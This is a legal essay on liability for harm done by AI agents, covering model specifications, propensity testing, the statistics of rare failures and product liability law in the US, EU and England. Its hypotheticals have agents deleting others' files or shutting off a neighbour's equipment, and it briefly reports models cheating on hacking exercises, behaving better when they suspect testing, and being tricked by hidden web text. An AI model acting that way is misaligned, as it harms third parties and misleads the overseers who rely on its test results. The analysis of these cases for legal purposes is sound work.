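One drawback of classifying agents by function is that a court has to decide how specifically to describe the function, as it does with circumstances. A reasonable limit is the job that the deployer gave the agent, or advertised to customers, before anything went wrong. A general assistant that both books flights and deletes files would then belong to a different class for each job.

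Agents in one functional class may also be less independent than they appear. If nine of ten companies that sell storage-clearing agents have built them on the same version of a model, all nine agents may delete the same file. Treating these as nine separate pieces of evidence of what is normal would count one model's behaviour nine times. The expert should therefore count each underlying version once and give less weight to closely related versions.

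In some lines of work, nearly every agent behaves badly. Kouremetis found that all but one of the 22 models cheated on the hacking exercises when nobody had warned them against it. Grouping by function therefore works well only with the normative reading, because the statistical reading would excuse almost everyone in such a group.

Descent would still matter as evidence. If a storage-clearing agent deletes a file it should have kept, an engineer investigating the error will look first at other deployments of the same version and at that version's parent. Descent also helps to decide who had been warned. A report that one version deletes shared files should worry everyone who uses that version or a variant of it, but it is much less relevant to users of an unrelated model. The rule about the forewarned ox is similar, except that here the warning applies to thousands of copies at once.

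A court could therefore take the standard of behaviour from the agent's function and use the agent's descent to find the cause and divide the loss between developer and deployer. The first agent to do a new kind of job would have no others to be compared with, so the court might have to rely on how people do the same job or on what the developer had published about how its model should behave.

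## The expected behaviour of an AI model

If a court compares an agent that clears shared storage with other agents that do the same job, it still has to decide what behaviour to expect of them. For a dog, a judge can rely on common knowledge. For an AI agent, the court could look at what the developer has published about its model, at test results, or at what users and other people expect.

These sources can conflict. Suppose a developer's published rules require its model to ask before deleting anything important, the model asked 95% of the time in tests, and the customer assumed it would always ask. If the model then deletes another team's file without asking, it has broken the developer's rule and acted contrary to the customer's expectation, but its behaviour is consistent with the tests, in which it failed to ask about one time in 20.

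### What developers publish

Several companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, including the well-known OpenAI Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Microsoft published its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI released on 29 October 2026 has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Values this general would settle few disputes, since both sides in a case about a deleted file could say that "care" supports them. But the Spec also contains narrower rules. One, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that the model should regard any side effects of its actions "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise",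 even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. This rules out the excuse that the agent mistook the shared storage for a practice environment, but it doesn't settle which side effects are acceptable.

Some examples in the Spec are more specific than its rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one in which an agent pays bills automatically but has to ask first if the bank details have changed. If a fraudster sent a false invoice with a new account number and the agent paid it without asking, a court could apply this example almost directly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. If so, they would mostly help in cases that a sensible company would not contest.

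An earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), included an example similar to the case of the deleted invoices. A user asks the model to delete old promotional e-mails. The approved response is to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover them. If the model starts deleting e-mails without showing the user which ones it will delete, that counts as a violation. The same version also recommended making a backup before any irreversible step and choosing methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users.

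According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Spec moved the general rule on controlling side effects from "root" to "user" level, though the sentence about treating side effects as real is still a root rule. No customer can override a root rule, but a user can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else. This may change little in practice, because users already had a good deal of say over which side effects to accept. The change makes sense when the files at risk belong to the user. In the cold-room case, however, the side effect falls on a neighbour, who would not want the wholesaler to decide how much protection he gets. He would have to rely on other rules, such as those on minimising harm.

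Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes it as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Another constraint, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. The outcome it forbids is clear, but courts will not need it to decide claims about ordinary accidents, such as spoiled food. For those, judges would have to turn to the broader principles.

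Anthropic's approach is closer to the South African test than OpenAI's is. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic explains in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. A judge who asks what a well-behaved mule would do also applies a human idea of character to something that is not human. The approach can cover situations that nobody anticipated, but two judges may disagree about what a virtuous agent would do with a full disk.

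The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a victim might first have to find out which model was running the agent.

### A target or a description

A court might treat these documents as evidence of how the models normally behave. Both companies warn against this. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to be open about the differences, for instance in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a description and partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. It gives four reasons why models depart from it:

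- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.
- Real use includes rare situations that no training can fully cover.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

These reasons can lead to very different rates of rule-breaking. If training has not caught up with a new rule, a model may break it every day, so breaking it is normal for that model. If the cause is a rare situation, the model may almost never break the rule. A court cannot determine from the document alone which of these happened, so the document is poor evidence on the statistical reading, which depends on how rare an act is.

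The documents are more useful on the normative reading, because they record what the developer thinks a well-behaved model would do. OpenAI says that publishing its aims lets people judge whether something a model does is "a bug or a feature", which is close to the question a court would have to answer. If a developer's document gives an act as an example of a violation, the developer can hardly argue later that the act was acceptable. This works only in the victim's favour, because a developer should not be able to make bad behaviour acceptable by leaving it out of its document.

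A court would also have to choose between versions of the document. OpenAI's 2025 text instructed models to follow the version OpenAI had trained them on and to ignore earlier and later ones. The training version is a sensible starting point for a court too, because otherwise a developer could lower the standard for a model already in use by publishing a weaker document. But if the developer promises more in a later version and presents that promise as applying to the existing model, it should have to keep the promise.

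### What tests measure

*Propensity evaluations* measure what a model tends to do when it could also do something else, whereas some other tests measure what it is able to do. For example, an agent may be able to delete any file on a disk, but a court would want to know how often it deletes one that somebody needs.

Outsiders can base a propensity evaluation on a developer's own document. *SpecEval* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic audit of this kind, covered 16 models from six developers. A language model wrote 2,360 prompts to test the statements in the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All 16 models answered the prompts, and another language model judged how well each answer complied with the relevant statement.

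Such an audit is useful to a court because anyone with access to the models can repeat it. But the judging model sometimes makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports a violation in one answer out of 100, the audit cannot distinguish a model that breaks a rule once in 1,000 answers from one that never does. A model also wrote the prompts, so they may not cover everything real users ask for.

OpenAI released its own set of tests in March 2026, with a chart of how well its successive models complied with each section of the Spec. It believes the chart shows real and broad improvement, although a small part of the difference arises because it judged older models by newer rules. OpenAI also says the tests give only a "low-resolution view", because they use few prompts for such a broad document. The public prompts cover text conversations, while OpenAI measures the behaviour of agents internally. That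 is a serious gap for a liability rule, because it is agents that delete files and switch off compressors.

Developers also see how their models behave inside the company. Anthropic's web page *Alignment* lists a report from 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Such examples show that an act is possible, but to calculate how often it happens, a court would also need to know how many similar tasks the model carried out without trouble.

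### Whether models have stable dispositions

Test results help to predict a model's behaviour only if the model has a stable disposition. Such a disposition can produce different behaviour in different circumstances. A dog that always guards its food and never guards a tennis ball is consistent. Agents that cheat less after a strict warning, or more after seeing a teammate get away with it, may likewise have stable dispositions that respond to circumstances. Behaviour that changes with details that ought not to matter, such as slight differences in wording, is a more serious problem.

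An engineer could check for this by phrasing the same request in 20 ways and running each version 1,000 times. Suppose the agent asks before deleting in 60% of runs overall. If nearly every wording gives between 57% and 63%, which is about as much variation as chance would produce, then 60% is a good description of the agent. But if 12 wordings give 100% and the other eight give 0%, the average is still 60%, though it doesn't describe the agent's behaviour under any wording. A customer who uses one of those eight wordings has a strong claim under the normative reading, because whether a well-behaved agent asks first would not depend on whether she writes "remove duplicates" or "clear out duplicates".

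In the fine-tuning experiments, variants with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways, which is some reason to be cautious about averages. But researchers had deliberately trained those variants on bad examples, so they may be less stable than an ordinary commercial model.

Developers try to build dispositions that hold in new situations, which researchers often call *character training*. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, which, according to Azar, includes producing synthetic data and ranking responses. For instance, a model can write example conversations that fit the constitution, or compare two answers and pick the one that fits better. The last reason OpenAI gives for departures from its Spec is that trained dispositions sometimes generalise wrongly to new situations.

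Researchers can also look for character traits in a model's internal activity. For example, they record the activity while the model flatters people and again while it answers candidly. The average difference between the two is called a *persona vector*. An expert could compare the model's activity with this vector before and after an update, and might find that it had moved towards flattery. That would be some evidence of a changed disposition, even if the model had not yet flattered anyone in a test. It would not show that the trait caused a particular act, and a trait like flattery has no obvious connection with a cold room.

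### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose a storage agent never deleted a file that somebody needed in 10,000 independent test runs. Its developer may present this as proof that the agent does not delete needed files.

The record shows less than it seems to. If the agent has a probability *p* of deleting such a file in any one run, the probability of seeing no deletion in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

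(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its incident rate is about 3 in 10,000. If businesses then give the agent 100 million tasks, the test record is compatible with up to about 30,000 incidents.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents compatible with this in 100 million tasks |
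|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 2,360 | 0.13% | 127,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |

The second row shows what a perfect score on every *SpecEval* prompt would prove about one model, if each prompt counted as one independent run. These figures show how many incidents a clean record cannot rule out. They are not predictions, since the true number of incidents may be zero.

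The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the developer ran the same 50 scenarios 200 times each, it learned little about how the model behaves in other scenarios. Developers have probably also trained the model to handle the scenarios they think of testing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a better method than waiting for an incident. Some queries are far more likely than others to produce a given bad behaviour. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries produces it once in 100,000 attempts, the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 1,000. If the trend continues, the worst of a million queries would produce it about once in ten attempts. The researchers found that the largest probabilities do grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviours such as helping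 with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

A developer with 10,000 test queries could therefore forecast what might happen in 10 million, though 100 million would be beyond the range the researchers demonstrated. A court should give such a forecast more weight than a clean record. The forecast would also count against a developer that saw the trend and released the agent anyway.

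Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. If they behave better when they suspect this, their measured dispositions will differ from their real ones, however many runs there are.

### Out of character or part of the character?

Suppose the agent deletes a needed file in 3 out of every 10,000 runs on average. The developer could argue that an act that happens about 30,000 times in 100 million tasks is part of the agent's character. The weights are the same in every run, so the agent had the same dispositions when it deleted the file on Tuesday as when it left a similar file alone on Monday.

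People usually call an act out of character when it conflicts with how the person or animal behaves on the whole, even if something in its make-up could have produced the act. If the term covered only acts that nothing in the make-up could have produced, nothing a fixed version of a model does could ever be out of character. The same would be true of a gentle horse, which may also have some tiny standing probability of kicking a child who pats it. Ulpian still made the horse's owner pay.

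It also helps to know why the act is rare. The agent might delete the wrong file at random in 3 out of 10,000 cases when it clears ordinary full disks. Or 3 disks in 10,000 might contain an unusual kind of folder that the agent deletes every time. The test record would look the same, but an engineer could tell the two apart by replaying the incident. The second pattern is easier to fix. It also looks more like a trait, because the agent reliably does something wrong in certain circumstances.

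The team that lost its file is equally badly off in both cases, and on the normative reading its claim succeeds in both. The reason for the rarity matters more for later decisions, such as which company should bear the loss and what to tell other customers.

### What users and the public expect

The neighbour in the cold-room case has probably never read a model specification or a system card. A rule meant to protect him should take some account of what he could reasonably expect from a machine that controls his cold room.

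For many jobs, people can base their expectations of an AI model on how a person should do the work. The 2025 version of the Model Spec does this when it describes the model as "a conscientious employee reporting to the user or developer". A conscientious employee who has to free up disk space does not delete another team's file to do it. Most people would agree on that without knowing anything about AI.

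Comparing an agent to an employee is less useful when the agent works in a way that no employee could. An agent can sort 100,000 files in a few minutes, and a customer who had to approve each deletion might as well do the job herself. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that asking for trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically. People have not yet had time to agree on which deletions an agent should ask about first.

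Expectations also depend on experience. If agents often lose files, people will come to expect it, and a test based on what people predict would excuse the loss, just as the statistical reading does. A court should instead ask what people are entitled to expect, which brings it back to a standard of good behaviour.

OpenAI invites the public to comment on its Spec and says that many changes have come from public feedback. This feedback is useful evidence about what people want, but those who comment are probably not typical of people who live near a cooling plant, and OpenAI still decides what goes into the Spec.

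### Vague promises and broad warnings

Suppose a developer called Alder promises that its agent will never delete the only copy of a file without asking. Its rival Birch promises only that its agent will "act with care", and warns that agents may sometimes take unexpected actions, including deleting files. Both agents delete the only copy of a customer's accounts. If a court judged each developer by its own statements, Alder would be liable. Birch would argue that it had broken no promise and had warned everyone what to expect. Alder's lawyers would then advise it to replace its specific promise with wording like Birch's.

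The published documents have already moved towards general principles, though there is no sign that fear of liability was the reason. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. Legal risk still influences these documents, as one goal of the 2025 version of the Model Spec was to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm".

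Developers also have reasons to be precise. OpenAI uses the Spec to coordinate its staff and make its models more predictable for customers, and it argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. Since Anthropic trains Claude directly on its constitution, a vaguer text might produce a worse model.

These reasons would not protect victims if a developer kept a detailed document for training and a vague one for the public. OpenAI stated in 2025 that the public Spec might not include every detail but was fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intended. A developer may have good reasons to keep some details private, such as rules that would help people misuse a model. But a court should be able to order a developer to disclose any internal instructions about the kind of act in dispute.

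### A public standard

One way to remove the incentive is to have someone other than the developer set the standard. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world now publish model specifications but have little independent guidance on how to write them. They propose such guidance and list eight open problems.

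Guidance on how to write a good specification does not set rules for how an agent should behave. A clear, complete specification could still permit an agent to delete files without asking. For liability, a public body would have to set some of the required behaviour itself for each type of job. It might require agents that manage storage to keep a recoverable copy for 30 days or get the customer's consent before a permanent deletion. Birch would then have to pay if its agent broke the rule, regardless of what its specification promised.

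The body would probably write the standard slowly, while models and their uses change quickly. Large developers would also have the most expertise to offer and might push for requirements that their products already met. The standard should therefore be a minimum, and a court should remain free to find that an agent had behaved badly in a way the standard did not cover.

A minimum standard reduces the original problem but doesn't eliminate it. If Alder promises more than the standard requires, it may have to pay in cases where Birch does not. One answer is to let only customers enforce the extra promise, since they may have chosen Alder because of it. Alder could charge them for the additional protection, and their neighbours would have the same rights as the neighbours of Birch's customers.

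### Reading ambiguity against the author

In contract law, courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and they could do the same with a model specification. If it were unclear whether "act with care" requires an agent to ask before permanently deleting something, the court would assume that it does. Birch would then gain nothing by replacing a clear promise with a vague one.

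This works best when a text has two plausible meanings. OpenAI says its own staff find passages where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. A court would also need to decide whose interpretation counts. OpenAI wrote its Spec primarily for people, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. An ordinary reader might therefore find a passage of the constitution unclear even though it is clear when read as Anthropic intended. It still seems fair to let the customer rely on the ordinary reading if the company used the document to reassure her.

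The approach fails against broad warnings such as "this agent may delete files that you need", which are not ambiguous. Developers would respond to the rule by adding more of them, much as companies add exclusions to contracts. Courts would need a separate rule that a warning does not change what counts as good behaviour. A sign on a stable door saying that the horse kicks may keep visitors at a distance, but it doesn't make the horse well behaved. A warning to the wholesaler protects the neighbour even less, because the neighbour never saw it.

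### Who holds the logs

In the cold-room case, the neighbour has only his spoiled stock as evidence. The wholesaler has the agent's instructions, the messages it read and the commands it sent to the compressors. The developer has the weights and most of the test results, and may also hold parts of the record that the wholesaler cannot see. For example, under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI could add its own messages to a model's input, and the business using the model might not know about them. The business would also see at most a summary of the model's hidden reasoning.

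Under an anomaly rule, a company that blames provocation would have to prove it. Companies should also have to prove any other fact their own records would show. For example, if the developer says this version never interferes with other people's equipment, it should produce the tests, including the ones that went badly. Missing records should count against the company that held them.

A useful log would contain the exact model configuration, the system prompt, everything the agent read and every action it took. The 2025 Spec also called for a record of the limits on each task, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. If such a record showed that the cold-room agent had permission to adjust only the wholesaler's own rooms, that would be enough to show that shutting off the neighbour's room was wrong, without statistical evidence.

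Logs from real use also help to estimate how often rare acts occur. If a developer can show 100 million real tasks without an incident, the upper bound on the rate falls to 3 in 100 million, which no ordinary test programme could match. These figures also reflect real behaviour rather than behaviour under test. But they are only as accurate as the reporting. If an agent deletes a file and nobody notices for a year, the log will show that task as a success.

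Keeping all this information puts confidentiality at risk, because an agent's log may contain private letters, customers' bank details and a competitor's prices. A court could let an independent expert examine the log in confidence, and the law could limit how long companies must keep it. Small businesses would need their AI supplier to store the logs, but storage is probably cheap compared with running the agent.

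If the company had to show that its agent could never do harm by chance, it would lose every case, and the anomaly rule would become strict liability for everything an agent does. The company should have to show only what happened, what might have caused it and how similar agents behave. The court would still have to decide whether a well-behaved agent would have asked before deleting the invoices, because even a complete log would not show this.

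## Product defect: existing liability for departures from a norm

Product liability law already makes companies pay, without proof of carelessness, for harm caused by products that fall short of a standard. If it also covers an AI agent that deletes invoices or shuts off a neighbour's cold room, an anomaly rule would add little. Whether it does depends on the standard and on which losses count, and both differ between American, European and English law.

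### A cracked bottle

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand as she was putting it into a refrigerator. The Supreme Court of California inferred that the bottler had been negligent and let her recover damages. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but thought the bottler should have to pay even if it had taken every care. The court adopted his view in 1963, and most other states followed.

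The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later summary of American law, distinguishes several kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose a factory makes a million bottles. If one has a hairline crack, that bottle has a manufacturing defect, and the factory has to pay anyone the bottle injures. If all million are too thin because they were designed that way, an injured person has to show that the company should have chosen thicker glass, which is much closer to a negligence claim.

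A manufacturing defect resembles behaviour contrary to the nature of a kind because in both cases a court compares an individual product or animal with a norm and ignores how careful the defendant was. But the court compares a bottle with its maker's own plan, and a mule with a public idea of how mules should behave.

### Identical copies

An agent that deletes a customer's invoices fits the definition of a manufacturing defect badly. Its behaviour is unusual, but the copy of the model that did it is almost certainly identical to the thousands of copies that did no harm. An engineer could check this by comparing their checksums, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. A cracked bottle, by contrast, breaks because it differs from the other bottles.

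Some AI failures count as manufacturing defects, such as when a server loads a damaged copy of the weights or a hosting company runs a compressed version that the developer never approved. But a victim can't rely on this kind of defect when an intact model misbehaves.

The customer could reply that a model's intended design is the behaviour its developer intends. The developer decides how the model should behave, perhaps in a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and then tries to train a model that fits. On this view, the document corresponds to the drawings and training to the factory. If the document requires the model to ask before deleting files, a model that deletes them without asking departs from its intended design, however carefully the developer trained it.

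This reply has some force. If the design were just the weights, whatever came out of training would be the design by definition, and even a complete training failure would not count as a manufacturing defect.

However, the reply also applies too broadly. No carmaker intends its cars to roll over on a bend. If the intended result counted as the design, a car built exactly to plan would have a manufacturing defect whenever it rolled over, and the law would not need a separate category of design defects. Courts keep the categories apart because judging a design involves trade-offs. A lower car is harder to roll but less useful on rough ground, and an agent that asks before every deletion is safer but slower.

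The reply works best for specific promises. If a developer has promised that its agent will never delete the only copy of a file without asking, the developer has already weighed safety against speed, and a court does not have to weigh them again. If the developer has promised only that the agent will act with care, the court has to weigh them itself, as in a design-defect case. The reply would therefore give developers another reason to promise less.

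Courts could also treat each run of the agent as a separate item, so that 10,000 runs are like 10,000 bottles and the run that deleted the invoices is the cracked one. This fits services where customers pay for completed tasks and never receive a copy of the software. But product liability applies to a product that a company has supplied. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so they may be reluctant to treat a single run as one.

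### Malfunctions and safer designs

Under the *malfunction doctrine*, an American court may infer that a product was defective even if the victim cannot say what was wrong with it. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that it was not solely the result of other causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on a refrigerator's wiring and the defendants blamed on grease on the stove. New York's highest court held that the case could go to trial because the family's experts had ruled out the stove.

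The doctrine would help the neighbour in the cold-room case because he would not have to know whether the cause was the model's training, the agent's design or a damaged file. But he would have to deal with other explanations himself, such as a bad instruction from the wholesaler or a message from an intruder. In South Africa, by contrast, it is the dog's owner who has to prove that the dog was provoked.

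He would also have to show that such incidents ordinarily result from a defect. This is easy when a refrigerator catches fire, because everyone knows that a sound one does not. But the developer could say that even the best agents shut off the wrong equipment once in 10,000 nights, so the incident does not suggest a defect. The court would then have to decide how well a sound agent behaves, a question the doctrine was supposed to let the neighbour avoid.

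A design claim avoids the problem of identical copies because a bad design affects all of them. Suppose the developer could have added a lock that stops the agent from touching other people's equipment. Without the lock, the developer expects ten harmful shutdowns across all its customers, at $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. If the lock costs $50,000, leaving it out probably makes the agent defective. If it costs $500,000 because many plants share their controls, a court may well find the design reasonable, leaving the neighbour to bear his own loss.

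An anomaly rule would make the companies pay in both cases. Where the lock costs $500,000 and would prevent $200,000 of damage, though, the rule might change only who bears the loss, because paying for the damage is cheaper than installing the lock.

Design claims are harder to prove when the proposed alternative design is different training. An expert would have to show that other training methods would have prevented this act without making the model worse, and only the developer may be able to test that. Some American states also allow a claimant to argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. This is closer to the test of the well-behaved mule, but consumers have few settled expectations about agents that run cooling plants.

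Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of using negligence to govern the development and release of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. A developer that unreasonably left out the cheap lock could be liable for negligence, but the neighbour would have no negligence claim if the developer had reasonably left out the expensive one.

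### The safety a person is entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids many of these problems. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. A model version released in November 2026 therefore falls under the older rules. If its weights are replaced in February 2027 but its name stays the same, a court may have to decide whether the developer has placed a new product on the market.

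Article 4 expressly includes software among products. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An AI company that publishes its model's weights to attract paying customers would probably not qualify for this exemption.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. This is a normative test, and the copy that did the harm doesn't have to differ from other copies. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

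- how the manufacturer presented the product and what instructions it gave;
- any use that was reasonably foreseeable;
- how the product's ability to go on learning or acquire new features affects it;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it;
- when it left the manufacturer's control, if the manufacturer kept control of it after the sale.

The third and fifth points matter most for AI. Suppose a household agent behaves well when a family buys it, then learns from their habits to switch off the heating at night, and the pipes freeze and burst. Under Article 11, the manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the product was fine on the day of sale if the defect lies in software within its control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

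Article 7 also limits how far a claimant can rely on comparisons between models. A product does not count as defective just because a better one exists, whether that one came out earlier or later. The large gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's cheating tests would not by itself prove that Gemini 3.8 Flash was defective, but it would be evidence of what people are entitled to expect from an agent.

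### Obvious malfunctions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring courts to presume a defect in several situations, including when the damage resulted from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

This presumption is the closest thing in the Directive to an anomaly rule. If a household agent shuts off the boiler during a hard frost when nobody asked it to, the family can point to what happened without explaining the model's weights. The victim of an unprovoked dog bite is in much the same position. The presumption would help less with a health chatbot that recommends a slightly excessive dose, because only an expert might notice the mistake.

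Article 4 does not define "malfunction", so a developer could argue that its model was working exactly as built. That argument should fail for the same reason that a mule's owner cannot defend a claim by showing that the mule's legs worked normally. But when an agent makes a poor decision on a hard question, it will be difficult to say whether it malfunctioned. The developer can also rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the family's instructions caused the shutdown.

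The Directive also has two rules for missing evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can request relevant evidence that the company holds, and the court presumes a defect if the company does not disclose it. Courts must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for instance because of technical complexity. These rules would provide much of what an anomaly rule would need for handling logs.

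The Directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Very rare behaviour, for which a developer might invoke this defence, can still be discoverable. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs of a known type, 30,000 test runs would have about a 95% chance of revealing it, so the defect is discoverable even if the developer stopped after 500. The defence is more plausible if the behaviour depends on a kind of situation that no researcher had thought of.

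Claimants do better under the Directive than under South African law when a third party's act contributed to the damage. Article 13 does not let a company reduce its liability on that ground. If someone uses hidden text on a web page to trick a defective agent into causing harm, the manufacturer must pay in full. The manufacturer can still argue that the agent was not defective, because no one is entitled to expect an agent to withstand a perfect forgery. The victim's own fault, however, may reduce or remove the liability.

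### Losses outside the Directive

These rules would not help the neighbour in the cold-room case. The Directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as his business stock. The exclusion seems even wider for data, because the Directive covers only data "not used for professional purposes". The customer who lost two years of invoices would probably recover nothing if they were business records, while someone who lost family photographs could claim.

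There are also fewer possible defendants. The manufacturer is liable, and sometimes an importer or another supplier is too, but a business that merely uses an agent usually is not. Such a business does count as a manufacturer, however, if it puts its own name on the product, develops it for its own use, or substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Unless safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Fine-tuning could meet this test, but writing an ordinary system prompt probably would not.

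Bjarte Askeland's *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the gap for business property. In its example, an AI-controlled drone drops a heavy load on a greenhouse and causes 200,000 Norwegian kroner of damage and lost business. Norwegian courts developed a form of strict liability without a statute during industrialisation, and the Supreme Court recognised it in a 1905 case about a water pipe. Several recent writers would no longer apply it to products that damage business property, partly to bring Norway into line with other European countries. Askeland would apply it to AI, and argues that those writers did not consider AI.

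An anomaly rule could fill the same gap, but EU countries have limited freedom to adopt one. Article 3 prevents them from making the Directive's protection stricter or weaker unless the Directive allows it, though Article 2 preserves national claims based on something other than a defective product. A rule that makes deployers liable for what their agents do would probably be allowed. But developers could argue that a rule making them liable because their models fell short of good behaviour is in substance product liability, and so barred by Article 3.

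According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, all 27 member states must write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in June, only about a third had published draft bills. Victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, they would have to rely on the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

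### The English Legal Statement

England has no comparable new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has set out how it thinks existing law applies to AI harms. The final version of its Legal Statement dates from 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but they will probably pay attention to it because few AI cases have come before them.

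The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", however it is engineered. The definition covers both well-behaved and badly behaved systems, so a court can apply it without choosing a reference class. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the difficulties that autonomy creates: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by users. But autonomy is not itself a ground of liability, so a claimant still needs one of the ordinary legal routes.

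Vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, does not cover the acts of an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the UKJT's reasoning that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable when an employee uses AI carelessly.

Hospitals and employers owe some duties that they cannot pass on to anyone else, and these provide a partial substitute. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks that an NHS trust could be liable if a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool harms a patient, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. This comes close to strict liability for AI, but it protects only people who are already owed such a duty, and the wholesaler probably owes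 none to its neighbour.

Most other victims without a contract would have to rely on negligence. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports the UKJT's view that developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while developers of general-purpose models are mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A firm that builds a cooling agent on someone else's model is therefore more likely to be liable than the company that trained the model, even if the harmful disposition came from training.

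The UKJT also thinks that firms may be more likely to owe a duty of care if they send out updates to address safety risks. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage firms from updating, but thinks the risks of not updating will probably outweigh that incentive. The Directive creates less of this problem because a manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, whether or not it supplies them.

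### Acts that nobody could foresee

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Read alone, this passage seems to go much further and describe strict liability with one exception.

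Freshfields places the passage in the discussion of causation, which makes the claim more modest. A careless company cannot escape liability merely because the AI system made the final decision. Here the UKJT compares an autonomous AI system to a child. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the chain of causation. A careful wholesaler has not started such a chain, so the passage does not help the neighbour.

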